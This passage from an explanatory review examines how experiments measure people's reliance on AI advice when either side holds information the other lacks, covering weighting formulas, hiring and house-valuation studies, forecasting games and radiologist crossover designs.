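The formula gives the best constant weight, but people with private information can often do better by changing the weight from case to case. If the AI in the garden example values a house with a garden at $200,000, the best final estimate is $215,000. Someone whose first estimate was $240,000 needs a weight of 0.63 to reach it. Someone who started at $190,000 needs a weight of 2.5, because the best estimate lies beyond the advice.

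A researcher who caps weights at 1 would miss this correct use of private information. The best constant weight can also exceed 1. *Combination of measurements and the BLUE method* (2016) shows that the noisier of two estimates gets a negative weight when the correlation between them is higher than the ratio of the smaller error to the larger one. If the human's estimate is the noisier one, the advice then gets a weight above 1. This might happen when one misleading fact affects both estimates, but the human's more.

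*Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* tests whether people nevertheless use a constant weight, whatever they know about the case. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* suggests a more direct measure, asking people how much the algorithm should adjust its forecast for information it does not use. In the garden example, the right answer is plus or minus $15,000, regardless of the person's first estimate.

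Researchers also have to estimate *h*, *a* and *r* from data. According to *A Bayesian Framework for Combining Valuation Estimates* (2007), sampling error affects the weights in small samples, especially when the two estimates are closely related. If *h* and *a* are both 1 and *r* is 0.9, the best weight is 0.5, but an estimate of it from 20 cases has a standard error of about 0.49. An experiment of that size could not show whether people gave the advice too much or too little weight.

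Kumar and colleagues used the true number of objects to calculate the best weight for each trial, limited it to between 0 and 1, and compared it with the weight people actually gave. This benchmark relies on hindsight, which Hullman and colleagues advise against, and it tends to move the best weight towards the middle of the range. In the first row of the table, the best policy is to adopt the advice every time. But the human's slips sometimes cancel part of the AI's error, so if the errors are normally distributed, the trial-by-trial weights average only about 0.71. A participant who correctly adopted all the advice would therefore appear to rely on it too much.

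### What else changes with the information

Changing who knows what usually changes other things that could affect reliance, such as the AI's accuracy. Holstein and colleagues' model was about 11 points less accurate without the three withheld facts, so people who followed it less than they followed the full version might have been reacting to its errors rather than to their own extra knowledge. Guo and colleagues kept accuracy similar by adding noise to the inputs of the AI that used six facts. Its average error was then 14.30% of the price, compared with 14.51% for the AI that used four. However, some of its errors came from artificial noise that would not exist in practice.

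Researchers can also match two AIs' accuracy by choosing the cases. In a second experiment, on image classification, Hemmer and colleagues used one AI that misclassified 26.66% of test images and another that misclassified 33.75%. They selected 15 images on which each AI made four errors. This left the AIs unaltered, but the comparison applies only to those images, not to the AIs' usual performance.

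It can be a mistake to match the human's accuracy to the AI's as well. When *h* equals *a*, the formula gives a best weight of 0.5 for any correlation below 1, so two conditions could differ greatly in how much information the human and the AI share yet justify the same average weight. They would still differ in the benefit of combining the estimates. With *h* and *a* both 1, the variance of the final error is 0.5 if the errors are unrelated and 0.9 if their correlation is 0.8.

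An extra fact for the human also increases the total information available. If people with an AI make better decisions when they have a patient's history, the history may have helped them directly without making them any better at using the AI. The remedy is to cross the human's information with the presence of the AI, as in this invented example:

| Human's information | Alone | With AI | Gain from AI |
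|---|---|---|---|
| Scan only | 70% | 78% | 8 points |
| Scan and history | 80% | 83% | 3 points |

People are most accurate with both the history and the AI, but the AI improves their accuracy less when they have the history. Comparing only their accuracy in the two conditions with the AI would not show this. Crossover studies with radiologists use the same two-by-two design (with or without the history, with or without the AI).

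Extra facts can make the task easier too, and people may need less advice on easy cases whatever the AI knows. Researchers should therefore measure unaided performance in every information condition, which also gives them the *h* they need to calculate the best weight. Hemmer and colleagues did this by asking for an estimate before showing the advice, both with and without the photograph. But people who commit to an answer first may stick to it, as the experiment with veterinary radiologists suggested. Measuring unaided performance in separate blocks avoids that problem but requires more cases.

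People given an extra fact also have more to read, so they may run out of time or pay less attention to the advice. Researchers can show the other group an equally long fact with no predictive value, such as the house's listing number, and record how long everyone spends on each case. Guo and colleagues' disguised features also kept the amount of reading similar, because participants saw the same six rows whichever AI they used.

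People may also have had more practice with some facts than with others. Hemmer and colleagues gave participants two practice houses, while Holstein and colleagues gave them 12 and revealed the true price after each one. Participants should have the same amount of practice and feedback in each condition, with enough variation in the fact withheld from the AI for them to learn its value. The practice cases should not teach a shortcut, such as always guessing higher than the AI because the withheld fact always raises the price. Holstein and colleagues prevented this by choosing houses so that the withheld facts would raise the model's prediction for half and lower it for the other half.

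Participants may not realise that the AI lacks a fact they can see. If they assume the AI has already taken the photograph into account, they have no reason to correct its advice, so participants who don't use private information may not have recognised it as private. Holstein and colleagues randomly assigned people to receive no notice of the facts the AI lacked, one notice at the start, or a notice at the start and another beside every house. Kumar and colleagues used an empty jar to show every participant what the adviser could see.

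Telling people that the AI lacks some information can also lower their general opinion of it. One participant told Holstein and colleagues that the predictions had not helped at all, "especially since they were missing information". To keep the conditions comparable, a researcher can tell people in the equal-information condition that the AI has the same facts as they do. Within each information condition, randomising whether people are told what the AI knows separates the effect of the facts from the effect of being told about them.

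Order is a further problem in within-subject experiments. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), 752 people screened job candidates for 20 rounds with the same information as the AI, then for 20 more with an extra fact the AI lacked. The difference between the two halves therefore also includes the effects of practice and fatigue. This matters less for the study's main comparison, which was between groups who saw different amounts of the AI's reasoning. An experiment on the effect of the information itself needs both orders. Even then, carry-over may be unequal, because people who start by correcting an AI for a missing fact may continue to override it when they have nothing to add.

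### Complementarity potential

Hemmer and colleagues developed a way to describe how much a human and an AI could gain from working together. In their example, the two decide 25 cases separately. The AI makes 13 errors and the human makes 15, including 5 cases that both get wrong.

| | Human right | Human wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 2 | 10 |
| AI wrong | 8 | 5 |

The complementarity potential is the number of errors made by the better party working alone, here the AI with 13. The human is right on 8 of these, which make up the inherent potential because the pair could avoid them by always picking the better of the two answers. The other 5 are the collaborative potential, since to avoid them the pair would have to reach an answer that neither gave alone.

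Suppose the pair then makes 9 errors together, 4 fewer than the AI's 13, which is 31% of the potential. They correct the AI in 3 of the 8 cases that the human had right and 3 of the 5 that both had wrong, but they also get 2 cases wrong that the AI had right. The net reduction of 4 is therefore 6 corrections minus 2 new errors.

The same method works for numerical estimates, using the size of each error instead of a count. The total potential depends only on the better party's error. As long as the AI remains better overall, giving the human more information changes how the total is divided but not its size. In the house-price experiment, the photographs moved about $19,000 of the average potential from the collaborative part to the inherent part.

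However, inherent potential cannot all be realized, because it includes cases that one party got right by luck. A person who guessed at random on 13 yes/no questions that the AI got wrong would be right on about half of them, but nobody could have known which guesses to keep. The same problem arises in the first row of the table of clues, where the human has no information that the AI lacks. The best policy there is to always adopt the AI's advice, yet with normally distributed errors the human's estimate would be closer to the truth in about 27% of cases, and those cases count as inherent potential.

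### Measuring what one party knows and the other does not use

Guo and colleagues' method avoids this problem by asking how much better an ideal decision-maker could do with an additional piece of information. The value of a signal, such as the AI's forecast, is

value = best payoff from the decisions and the signal − best payoff from the decisions alone

Here the decisions are the ones a person has already made, and "best" means the highest average payoff anyone could achieve by using those decisions as evidence. If the person has already made full use of the signal, knowing it adds nothing, so its value is zero.

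Guo and colleagues illustrate their framework with the decision to carry an umbrella. A person loses 100 points for getting wet without one and 50 for carrying one on a dry day, so it is worth taking if the chance of rain is above one third. Suppose the person takes an umbrella on half of all days, and it rains on 60% of those days and 20% of the others. Someone who knew only these decisions would do best to copy them, losing an average of 20 points a day.

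Suppose the person also sees an AI's forecast. On days when they would otherwise go without an umbrella, the AI predicts rain half the time. It rains on 40% of the days when it predicts rain and on none of the days when it does not. Taking an umbrella whenever the AI predicts rain would reduce the average cost on these days from 20 points to 15. On the other days, the forecast does not change the best decision if the chance of rain is above one third whatever the AI predicts. The average cost over all days then falls from 20 points to 17.5, so the forecast is worth 2.5 points a day on top of the person's own judgment.

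In a real experiment, researchers have to estimate these probabilities. They train one statistical model to predict the right answer from people's decisions alone, and another to predict it from the decisions and the signal. For each case, they find the best choice according to each model and score both choices against the truth. They then average the difference in scores across cases. Guo and colleagues recommend cross-validation, because a flexible model can otherwise fit chance patterns. They also recommend checking that the predicted probabilities are accurate.

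The method can also measure how much information human decisions add to an AI's predictions. In a demonstration with chest X-rays, Guo and colleagues found that radiologists' written reports added information to the predictions of all five AI models tested, and that each model added information to the reports.

The signal can also be a single fact, so the method is a useful check on an information condition. If people have a fact that the AI lacks, and they use it, the fact should add a lot to the AI's predictions but little to people's own decisions. If it adds a lot to both, people are probably neglecting it. In data on deepfake videos, for example, knowing whether a face flickered added more to people's decisions than to the AI's predictions, so people could have gained more by using it.

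An AI's advice can have a high value even when the AI has no facts that the human lacks. Guo and colleagues' house-price experiment compared two AIs that were about equally accurate. The AI with the two disguised features could reduce the average error by 4.61 percentage points beyond what was achievable from people's own estimates. The AI without those features could still reduce it by 2.00 points, although people could see and interpret every fact it used, presumably because it combined the facts more consistently than they did. The difference between the two values is therefore better evidence of an information advantage than either value alone.

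## Laboratory experiments with unequal information

People follow an AI's advice less often when they have information the AI lacks. Laboratory experiments suggest that they may still adjust too little, or adjust by the same amount whether or not the extra information is relevant to the case.

### Hiring with a fact the AI lacks

In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang asked 752 people recruited online to act as hiring managers. Each candidate had ratings from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit. The researchers' formula for who should be hired weighted these ratings 1, 1.2 and 1.5, so personality fit mattered most. The AI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, never received the personality rating. Participants did not see it for the first 20 candidates but saw it for the next 20.

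Participants and the AI learned from the same ten past hiring decisions. These were hard to interpret from only two ratings, education and experience. In the published example, two past candidates both had a 3 for education and a 2 for experience, but only one got the job. Before the second phase, participants trained on the ten cases again with a rating for personality fit added, and the researchers told them that the AI didn't have this rating.

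The researchers chose the weights so that the AI would be more accurate than people who had the same two ratings but less accurate than people who had all three. Participants therefore had good reason to rely heavily on the AI at first and less afterwards.

For each candidate, participants decided alone, saw the AI's recommendation and decided again, earning 7.5 cents for every correct decision. They did not learn which decisions were correct. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups of about 250, which saw different amounts of the AI's reasoning. One group saw only a message that the AI was thinking. Another saw a brief argument, for example that a past candidate with a better education and the same experience had not been hired. The third saw three such arguments.

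| Reasoning shown | Agreement with AI, same facts | Agreement with AI, extra fact | Fall in agreement | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 11.5 points | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 8.7 points | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 9.0 points | 15.0 points |

All three groups became more accurate and agreed with the AI less once they had the extra rating. But in the groups that saw reasoning, agreement fell less (*p* = 0.006 for brief and 0.015 for extensive) and accuracy improved less (*p* = 0.042 and 0.002). The length of the reasoning made little difference to agreement. Chen, Gao and Liang conclude that seeing the reasoning made people trust the AI too much and neglect what only they knew. However, agreement measures reliance, not trust, and the researchers gave their trust questionnaire before the hiring task.

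To judge whether people relied on the AI too much, we need to know how far agreement should have fallen. The formula gives a rough estimate. If the ratings are spread evenly from 1 to 5 and the cut-off for hiring lies in the middle, the best decision based on all three ratings differs from the best decision based on education and experience alone for about a quarter of candidates. Someone who used the extra rating perfectly would therefore agree about 75% of the time with an AI that made the best use of the other two, and somewhat less often with an AI that made mistakes.

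By that standard, 77.3% is close to the right level and 81% to 82% is too high. The overall rate doesn't show whether people relied on the AI appropriately, because they could reject a quarter of its recommendations and still reject the wrong quarter. In the first phase, agreement of 88.7% was probably too low, since the AI used the same facts better than people did. Showing the reasoning moved people towards the right level in the first phase and away from it in the second.

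### Why agreement fell

The agreement figures include decisions where the person had already chosen the AI's answer. People who see personality fit will disagree with the AI more often before they see its advice, because they are using a rating the AI does not have. Agreement can then fall even if they respond to the advice just as they would without that rating.

Suppose that participants' first decisions match the AI's for 80% of candidates in the first phase and 62% in the second, and that they switch to the AI's choice in 40% of disagreements in both phases. Final agreement would be 80 + 8 = 88% in the first phase and 62 + 15 = 77% in the second. These invented figures nearly reproduce the fall in the group without reasoning, even though people's willingness to switch stays the same. The researchers recorded a first decision for every candidate, so they can calculate the switch fraction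 and check whether willingness to switch changed in the experiment.

The smaller fall in agreement in the groups that saw reasoning also depends on how one measures it. Extensive reasoning raised agreement by 2.0 percentage points in the first phase and 4.4 in the second. But people without reasoning disagreed with the AI on 11.3% of candidates in the first phase and 22.7% in the second, so there was twice as much disagreement to reduce. Extensive reasoning reduced it by 18% in the first phase and 19% in the second, and brief reasoning by 12% and 18%.

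Extensive reasoning may therefore have been about equally persuasive in both phases, but it was more harmful in the second because people's objections to the AI were more often correct then.

The accuracy gains have a similar problem. Chen, Gao and Liang report that reasoning made people modestly more accurate in the first phase, when following the AI was usually right, so those groups had less room to improve. If one group rose from 60% to 78% and another from 62% to 78%, the second would have gained two points less without using personality fit any worse. Comparing accuracy in the second phase directly avoids this problem, because the researchers assigned people to the groups at random.

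### The fixed order of the two phases

Everyone in the hiring experiment completed the equal-information condition first, so the 11.5-point fall in agreement may also reflect practice and fatigue from the first 20 candidates. Participants had also studied the ten past cases twice and had just heard that the AI lacked a useful rating. Withholding feedback limited how much they could learn from practice but could not prevent fatigue or boredom.

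The comparison between the reasoning groups is more secure. If practice, fatigue and retraining lowered agreement by 3 points in every group, they would not affect the difference between the falls of 11.5 and 8.7 points. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the groups differed much to begin with.

Practice and fatigue may not have affected the groups equally, because people who read three arguments about each of 20 candidates may have tired sooner than people who read none. Those who saw reasoning in the first phase had also got used to agreeing with the AI slightly more often. The experiment therefore measures the effect of seeing reasoning throughout the session, and some of the difference in the second phase could be carry-over from the first. The researchers matched the no-reasoning group's wait for each recommendation to the brief group's, but the extensive group waited longer.

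To address the fixed order, half the participants could see the personality-fit rating first and then work without it. If agreement rose by about 11 points when the rating was removed, practice and fatigue could not be the main explanation for the original fall, because they would have had to lower agreement in one order and raise it in the other.

Reversing the order is difficult because people cannot forget that a useful fact exists. In the original order, participants judge the first 20 candidates without knowing that personality fit matters, whereas in the reversed order they would know that the most important rating was missing. They might lose confidence in their own judgment and follow the AI more, or lose confidence in the AI because it lacks the same rating. Training with all three ratings could also have taught them how much education and experience count, which is hard to work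 out when two apparently identical candidates have different outcomes.

Equal information would then mean different things in the two orders, so there is no reason to expect the carry-over gap to be zero. Averaging the two orders would mix people who had never heard of personality fit with people who knew they were missing it, and the result would describe neither group.

A simpler design would use a control group. After the first 20 candidates, half the participants would train again with personality fit, and the other half would train again on the same two ratings. Both groups would then judge the same 20 new candidates. Practice, fatigue and the second training session would be the same in both groups, and the first phase would still measure each person's earlier behaviour. To separate the effect of seeing the rating from the effect of being told that the AI lacked it, the researchers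 could give some of the control group the same warning without showing them the rating.

### Using the same weight for every case

In the second phase of the hiring experiment, participants had the extra fact for every candidate. At work, people may know something important about one case and nothing useful about the next. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, by Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, tested whether people adjust their reliance when the value of their knowledge changes from case to case.

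The researchers proposed that people tend to follow what they call naive advice weighting. A person makes a forecast, looks at the algorithm's forecast, and then moves a fixed share of the way toward it. This leads people to rely too much on the algorithm when their private information is valuable and too little when it is not.

In an invented example, a shop manager's own sales forecasts are typically off by 10 units. The algorithm's are off by 20 when it lacks an important fact that the manager has, and by 5 when the missing fact hardly matters. If the two sets of errors are unrelated, the best-weight formula gives the algorithm a weight of 0.2 in the first kind of case and 0.8 in the second. A manager who always uses 0.5 has typical errors of about 11.2 and 5.6 units, compared with 8.9 and 4.5 under the best weights. Both errors are 25% larger than necessary, even though the manager relies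 on the algorithm by the right amount on average.

In the first of three experiments, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong asked participants to predict demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm's predictions. They confirmed that participants were biased towards giving those predictions a constant weight, and found that this bias increased prediction error by 20% to 61%.

A researcher could reach opposite conclusions about how the same people use private information, depending on the design. Suppose people can learn one suitable weight for the advice but find it hard to change that weight from product to product. In a between-subject experiment, those with valuable information about every product might settle on a weight near 0.2 and those with minor information on one near 0.8, and the researcher would conclude that people respond well to the value of their information. In a within-subject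 experiment that mixed the two kinds of product, people might use 0.5 throughout, and the researcher would conclude that they ignore that value.

Both conclusions could be correct. The between-subject experiment tests whether people find the right general level of reliance in a stable situation, while the mixed within-subject experiment tests whether they can tell which cases call for more or less reliance. Counterbalancing cannot reconcile the results, because the difference comes from participants having to deal with both kinds of case rather than from the order of the cases.

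A within-subject experiment in blocks would resemble the between-subject version more closely. In the hiring experiment, the information changed only once, and the researchers announced the change and provided new training. Participants needed to reconsider their approach only once and could have adopted a new constant weight for the second phase, so their large fall in agreement is compatible with naive weighting. Showing personality fit for a random half of the 40 candidates would be a harder test, and would also balance practice and fatigue between the conditions.

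People may find it easier to adjust if they know what the algorithm has already taken into account. In a second experiment, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong told participants which facts the algorithm used but not how it combined them, which they call feature transparency. Participants' prediction error was 25% lower because they were better at recognizing when to depart from the algorithm.

Feature transparency lists an AI's inputs, which makes it easy to notice a missing fact, while showing the AI's reasoning directs attention to the facts it used. The participants in the hiring experiment all knew what information the AI lacked, but seeing its arguments still increased their agreement with it.

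The instructions in the third demand experiment were meant to stop people from averaging. They encouraged people to start from the algorithm's prediction and change it only for their private information, and people's error fell by 34%. Because this was a separate experiment, the result does not establish that the new instructions reduce error by nine percentage points more than feature transparency does.

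To see why this approach can work better, suppose the algorithm predicts sales of 500 and the manager knows about a promotion that should add 100. The manager misjudges the season, which the algorithm has judged correctly, and so forecasts only 540. Averaging the two forecasts gives 520, while adding the promotion to the algorithm's forecast gives 600. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* derives a related result in a mathematical model, where asking people only for the adjustment leads to more accurate predictions than asking them for a complete forecast, because human forecasts contain random error.

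### Photographs of houses

Hemmer and colleagues used real houses instead of an invented formula, and showed photographs of them to about half the participants. Everyone saw the street, city, floor area and numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms, which the AI used to estimate prices. Participants valued 15 houses in random order, first alone and then with the AI's estimate and a range showing its uncertainty. The researchers analysed data from 101 people, 53 without photographs and 48 with them.

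| Average error | Without photographs | With photographs |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | $251,282 | $200,510 |
| AI alone | $163,080 | $163,080 |
| People with AI | $160,095 | $148,009 |

The photographs reduced people's error by about $51,000 when they worked alone but by only $12,000 when they had the AI's estimate. The AI's estimate reduced error by $91,000 without photographs and $53,000 with them, so people gained less from the advice when they already had more information.

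When people saw photographs, they and the AI together were significantly more accurate than the AI alone. Without photographs, their advantage of about $3,000 could easily have been due to chance. This supports the idea that people can add something useful to a better-performing AI when they have facts it lacks.

It is less certain how well people with photographs chose when to depart from the AI's estimate. They achieved 45% of the inherent potential (the improvement from always picking the better of their own estimate and the AI's), compared with 34% for people without photographs. But anyone who moves closer to their own estimate on every house will gain more on the houses where that estimate is better. The higher percentage could therefore reflect lower reliance on the AI in general, without any skill at spotting the houses whose photographs revealed something important.

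A within-subject version could test this by showing each person photographs of a random half of the houses. Some carry-over would remain, because people who had seen photographs would know what they were missing when they valued the other houses, but they could not use a photograph of one house to value another. Photographs are therefore easier to provide for some cases and withhold for others than a rating that changes how people understand every candidate.

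The between-subject design had its own weaknesses. The researchers recruited 60 people for each condition, then excluded 7 from the condition without photographs and 12 from the condition with them, some as statistical outliers. If the excluded participants were mostly poor estimators, removing them would make the photographs look more useful than they were. The comparison with the AI also rests on only 15 houses, and its significance test treats the AI's average error as a fixed number. Recruiting more participants would not show whether the result holds for other houses.

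### Professional valuers in Vienna

Professionals bring far more private knowledge to an experiment than ordinary participants do. Kmen, Navratil and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating human–machine collaboration through a comparative analysis*, tested 13 property professionals in Vienna (seven appraisers and six agents). Each valued 15 apartments, five under each of three conditions. The model they competed against and worked with was trained on 21,736 sales between 2018 and 2022, and the apartments in the experiment had sold in late 2023.

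In condition A, the valuers saw only the kinds of information the model used, including neighbourhood data, local incomes and economic indices. In condition B, they could use their normal methods, with maps, street views and nearby sales from 2022, but not the databases that would have revealed the price. Condition C was the same as B, except that the valuers also received the model's estimate.

| | Model's error | Valuers' error |
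|---|---|---|
| Condition A, same data | 10.5% | 18.3% |
| Condition B, normal methods | 9.1% | 11.7% |

In practice, the valuers and the model did not have equal information in condition A. The valuers knew the city and, because they took part in May 2024, had seen how the market developed after the model's data ended. But they had to read the facts from tables and charts that suited a computer better than a person. The larger error in condition A could reflect missing facts, an unfamiliar format or both.

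The researchers varied the order of conditions with a Latin square, but each condition had its own set of five apartments, which was the same for every valuer. Nisbet's spelling study had the opposite flaw, since it balanced the word lists but not the order of the tests. If the apartments in condition C were unusually hard to value, the AI's help would look less useful than it was, whatever the order of conditions. The model's error rose to 13.8% in condition C, which suggests that those apartments were harder, at least for the model.

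To make the conditions more comparable, Kmen and colleagues removed from each of B and C the two apartments on which the model had done worst. The model's error was then 5.5% in B and 5.4% in C. The valuers' average error was 9.1% with their normal methods and 9.6% when they also had the model's estimate, yet Kmen and colleagues describe the combined approach as the most accurate.

Eight of the 13 valuers had smaller errors with the model's help, and five had larger ones, including one whose error rose from 3.2% to 29.4%. The median error fell from 9.8% to 4.8%, close to the model's own. The researchers suggest that the model's estimates may have conflicted with good professional judgment. Chance is at least as plausible an explanation, because each valuer's average was based on only three apartments per condition. The five who did worse with help had an average error of 4.8% in condition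 B, against 11.9% for the rest, and people who do unusually well on three cases tend to do less well on the next three.

Removing the apartments with the largest model errors also removed the most useful cases for studying over-reliance. The model was wrong by more than 21% on one of these apartments, and most valuers had errors of around 20%. It was wrong by about 31.5% on another. Most valuers stayed close to its estimate, but two junior valuers moved away from it and came very near the true price.

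Departing from the model was generally not a good policy. The researchers had told the valuers that the model's estimate might be off by up to 15% in either direction. Valuers went outside that range in 10 of the 65 valuations in condition C, and 8 of those 10 were less accurate than the model's estimate. The valuers' extra knowledge may have done little to help them recognize when the model was wrong, or the stated range may have discouraged all but the most confident from disagreeing with it.

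Kmen and colleagues presented the model's estimate to the valuers as a human expert's, to prevent the label from affecting reliance, and told them the truth afterwards. The study is therefore about how professionals use a second estimate, and cannot show how they would treat one they knew came from an AI. The valuers also did not estimate the apartment's value before seeing the advice, so a weight of advice cannot be calculated.

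Dividing the valuers into three groups, each with a different assignment of apartment sets to conditions, would have removed the difference in difficulty from the comparison. However, thirteen people do not divide evenly into three groups, and the estimates would still have been imprecise. Because there were so few valuers, the researchers treated their study as exploratory and avoided significance tests.

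### When the AI knows more

In all of these experiments, the human had the extra information. It is also common for the AI to have information that the human lacks. Hemmer and colleagues give the example of a driver-assistance system with laser sensors whose readings the driver cannot see. People who lack the AI's extra information should usually follow its advice more, but they are also less able to check whether it is right.

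Liu and Sinchaisri tested a related idea in their forecasting game by suggesting to people that an AI knew more about them. In their mathematical model, a person combines a prior judgment with advice from an organisation's AI and from a personal AI assistant. If all three are equally precise, each gets a third of the weight. If the person believes that half the uncertainty concerns personal facts that only the assistant can use, the assistant's weight rises to about 0.45.

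In ten rounds of the game, the 69 participants could see the personal assistant's advice only if they typed a code before time ran out. The rounds formed five pairs. In one randomly chosen round of each pair, a message described the assistant as drawing on the participant's previous rounds. The advice stayed the same, so the message could change people's beliefs about what the AI knew without changing how accurate the advice was.

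Randomising within pairs protects this comparison from gradual changes over the session. The two rounds in a pair came one after the other, so practice and fatigue hardly differed between them, and both required a code of the same length. The tasks always came in the same order, but the message could appear with either task in a pair, so any difference in difficulty between the two should even out across participants.

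Code length, however, was confounded with order, because everyone started with four-character codes and ended with ten-character ones. People obtained the advice in 51% of the rounds with the shortest codes and 25% of those with the longest. Longer codes probably deterred them, but fatigue, different tasks and growing familiarity with the advice could also have contributed to the drop.

Carry-over can affect even the comparison within pairs, because someone who reads that the assistant uses their previous rounds will probably remember it after the message disappears. Every participant has seen the message by the end of the first pair, so later pairs compare people who have just been reminded of it with people who have not. Only the first round of the first pair compares people who have read the message with people who have not, and that comparison is between subjects, with about 35 people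 in each group.

It would also be hard to tell from these rounds whether the message changed the weight people gave the advice, because they obtained the advice in only about 250 of 690 rounds, and 20 of the 69 people never did. Those who entered the code may have been the people who valued the advice most. Liu and Sinchaisri's main results cover how often people obtained the advice and how they combined it with their own forecasts, but don't include a separate estimate of the message's effect.

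There is little direct evidence about advice from an AI that really does know more than the people it advises. Guo and colleagues' house-price experiment comes closest, since it disguised two facts so that one of its AIs could use them but people could not. In Kumar and colleagues' experiment with objects in a jar, the adviser sometimes had the better view, but the advice came from other people even when it was labelled as AI. Telling participants that an AI has private knowledge cannot substitute for giving it that knowledge. When the extra facts are real, the AI's advice improves, and people who see the right answers can learn that it deserves more weight. In the forecasting game, the message made no difference to the quality of the advice, and participants could have learned this too, because they saw the outcome after each round with the message.

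A small change to the hiring task would allow a direct test. The researchers could give the personality fit rating to the AI and withhold it from the participants. Under the same assumptions as before, an ideal AI would then contradict the best decision based on education and experience alone for about a quarter of candidates, and participants should accept its answer every time. In the original second phase, an ideal AI and an ideal participant would also have disagreed about a quarter of the time, but the participant should have rejected the advice. The disagreements would look much the same on screen, so participants could respond correctly only if the researchers told them who had the extra rating.

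## Crossover studies with radiologists

Radiologists are expensive to recruit and differ widely in skill, so researchers usually have each one read images both with and without AI. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, did this with 227 radiologists, most of whom they hired through companies at $7.50 to $13 per case. When they used only each radiologist's first condition, the standard error of the AI's effect on accuracy was about 4.5 times as large as with all the data. To match the full data's precision with one short block of cases per person, they would have needed roughly 20 times as many radiologists, or nearly 4,000.

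### Crossing AI predictions with clinical history

Every case in the experiment included a chest X-ray. The researchers added the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither, which made four conditions. The history consisted of the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. It can help a radiologist interpret an ambiguous X-ray. For example, a cloudy patch in the lung is often pus from pneumonia, but cancer becomes more likely if the patient has had no cough.

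The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 image classifier that estimates the probability of each of several conditions from the X-ray alone. The radiologists therefore had private information whenever they saw the patient's history. They knew the AI lacked this information because they had to answer a question about this correctly before starting. They had also studied 50 example X-rays with the AI's predictions.

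The radiologists gave a probability for each possible finding and, unless they had ruled it out, said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main results cover two broad findings, airspace opacity (cloudy areas in the lungs) and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

Five experienced chest radiologists set the correct answers by reading all 324 cases with the patients' histories. The researchers counted a finding as present if the panel's average probability was above 50%. They used a panel because many chest conditions have no definitive test, and doctors mostly order further tests for patients they already suspect of having the condition. A participating radiologist's error is the absolute difference between the probability they reported and the panel's answer, so reporting 30% for a finding the panel judged absent gives an error of 0.30.

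### Three designs with different weaknesses

Agarwal and colleagues ran the experiment in three versions, each with different radiologists.

| Design | Radiologists | What each radiologist read |
|---|---|---|
| New patients | 159 | 60 patients once each, 15 in each condition |
| Four sessions | 33 | The same 60 patients in all four conditions, at least two weeks apart |
| AI last | 35 | 50 patients without AI, then the same 50 with AI |

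Radiologists saw new patients in every condition, so they could not remember a case from an earlier one. The researchers randomly assigned them to the 24 possible orders of the four conditions. Some carry-over can remain, because two conditions included the AI and two did not. On average, two-thirds of the blocks without AI come after at least one block with AI, but only half of the blocks with AI come after the other block with AI.

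If a single use of the AI made radiologists permanently more accurate, this design would understate the AI's benefit by a sixth of that improvement. Carry-over could hide a benefit as large as the one the study found for clinical history only if a block or two with the AI reduced later errors by about a quarter, which seems unlikely.

The four-session design lets the researchers compare the same radiologist's judgments of the same patient in every condition. Each session included all 60 patients, 15 in each condition, and the researchers changed each patient's condition between sessions. The risk is that a radiologist remembers the patient or the AI's prediction from an earlier session.

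Showing the AI last removes part of that risk, since radiologists cannot remember a prediction they have not yet seen. But the measured benefit of the AI then includes any benefit from a second look at each X-ray. The researchers argue that the other two designs rule out a large learning effect. The AI's effect on error was also almost the same in this design as with new patients, which suggests the second look made little difference.

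### What the AI and the history changed

The radiologists did respond to the AI. When they had only the X-ray, their reported probabilities differed from the AI's by 0.212 on average. Seeing the AI's predictions reduced this difference by 18.3%. The table gives the estimated effects, with standard errors in brackets.

| Effect | All data | First condition only |
|---|---|---|
| AI on distance from its prediction | −0.040 (0.003) | −0.040 (0.013) |
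| AI on error | +0.003 (0.004) | +0.011 (0.018) |
| History on error | −0.009 (0.004) | −0.004 (0.017) |

The AI did not make radiologists more accurate on average. Using all the data, the 95% confidence interval for its effect on error runs from about −0.005 to +0.011. Average error was 0.226 when radiologists had only the X-ray, so the AI is unlikely to have reduced error by more than about 2%. The AI also slowed radiologists by 4%. The clinical history reduced error by 4.0%.

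The lack of improvement is surprising because the AI outperformed 78% of the radiologists. The researchers measured performance by how often a patient with a finding receives a higher probability than a patient without it, so guessing would score 0.5. The AI scored 0.85, and the best statistical combination of the AI's and a radiologist's judgments scored 0.88.

However, these results depend partly on who decides the right answer. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced the panel with the average judgment of the other participants, the AI outperformed only 43% of radiologists if those participants had seen the history, and 48% if they had not.

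The choice of standard matters even more for the clinical history. The panel had read the history too, so the 4.0% improvement among radiologists who read it may partly reflect the influence of the same notes rather than better diagnosis. When the standard came from participants who had seen only the X-ray, the history no longer reduced error (+0.003, standard error 0.004). The original panel is still the more sensible standard, because doctors with more information are presumably better judges.

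The AI moved the radiologists' reports by 0.040 without the history and about 0.038 with it, so this private information hardly changed their reliance. They could still have used the AI well, because the best adjustment may be small. For a person and an AI that are equally accurate, with a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the best weight on the AI is 0.50. If extra information makes the person's errors 4% smaller and leaves the correlation unchanged, that weight falls only to 0.46. The experiment was not precise enough to distinguish an adjustment of that size from none.

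The average effect also combines gains and losses that nearly cancel. The AI reduced error when it was confident that a finding was absent, but increased error when its prediction was in the middle of the range. It also seemed to help radiologists who were uncertain without it and to harm those who had confidently ruled a finding out.

The comparison by the radiologists' own confidence is less reliable, because a radiologist who gives a very low probability on one reading of an X-ray will probably give a higher one on the next, with or without AI. Sorting cases by the AI's prediction avoids this problem, because that prediction is the same every time.

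### How much the checks on order can prove

Agarwal and colleagues report no evidence that order affected accuracy. In one check, they used only the first condition each radiologist worked under. As the table shows, the AI's effect on the distance between radiologists' assessments and its prediction was the same as with all the data, which is good evidence that carry-over did not greatly distort the estimate of reliance.

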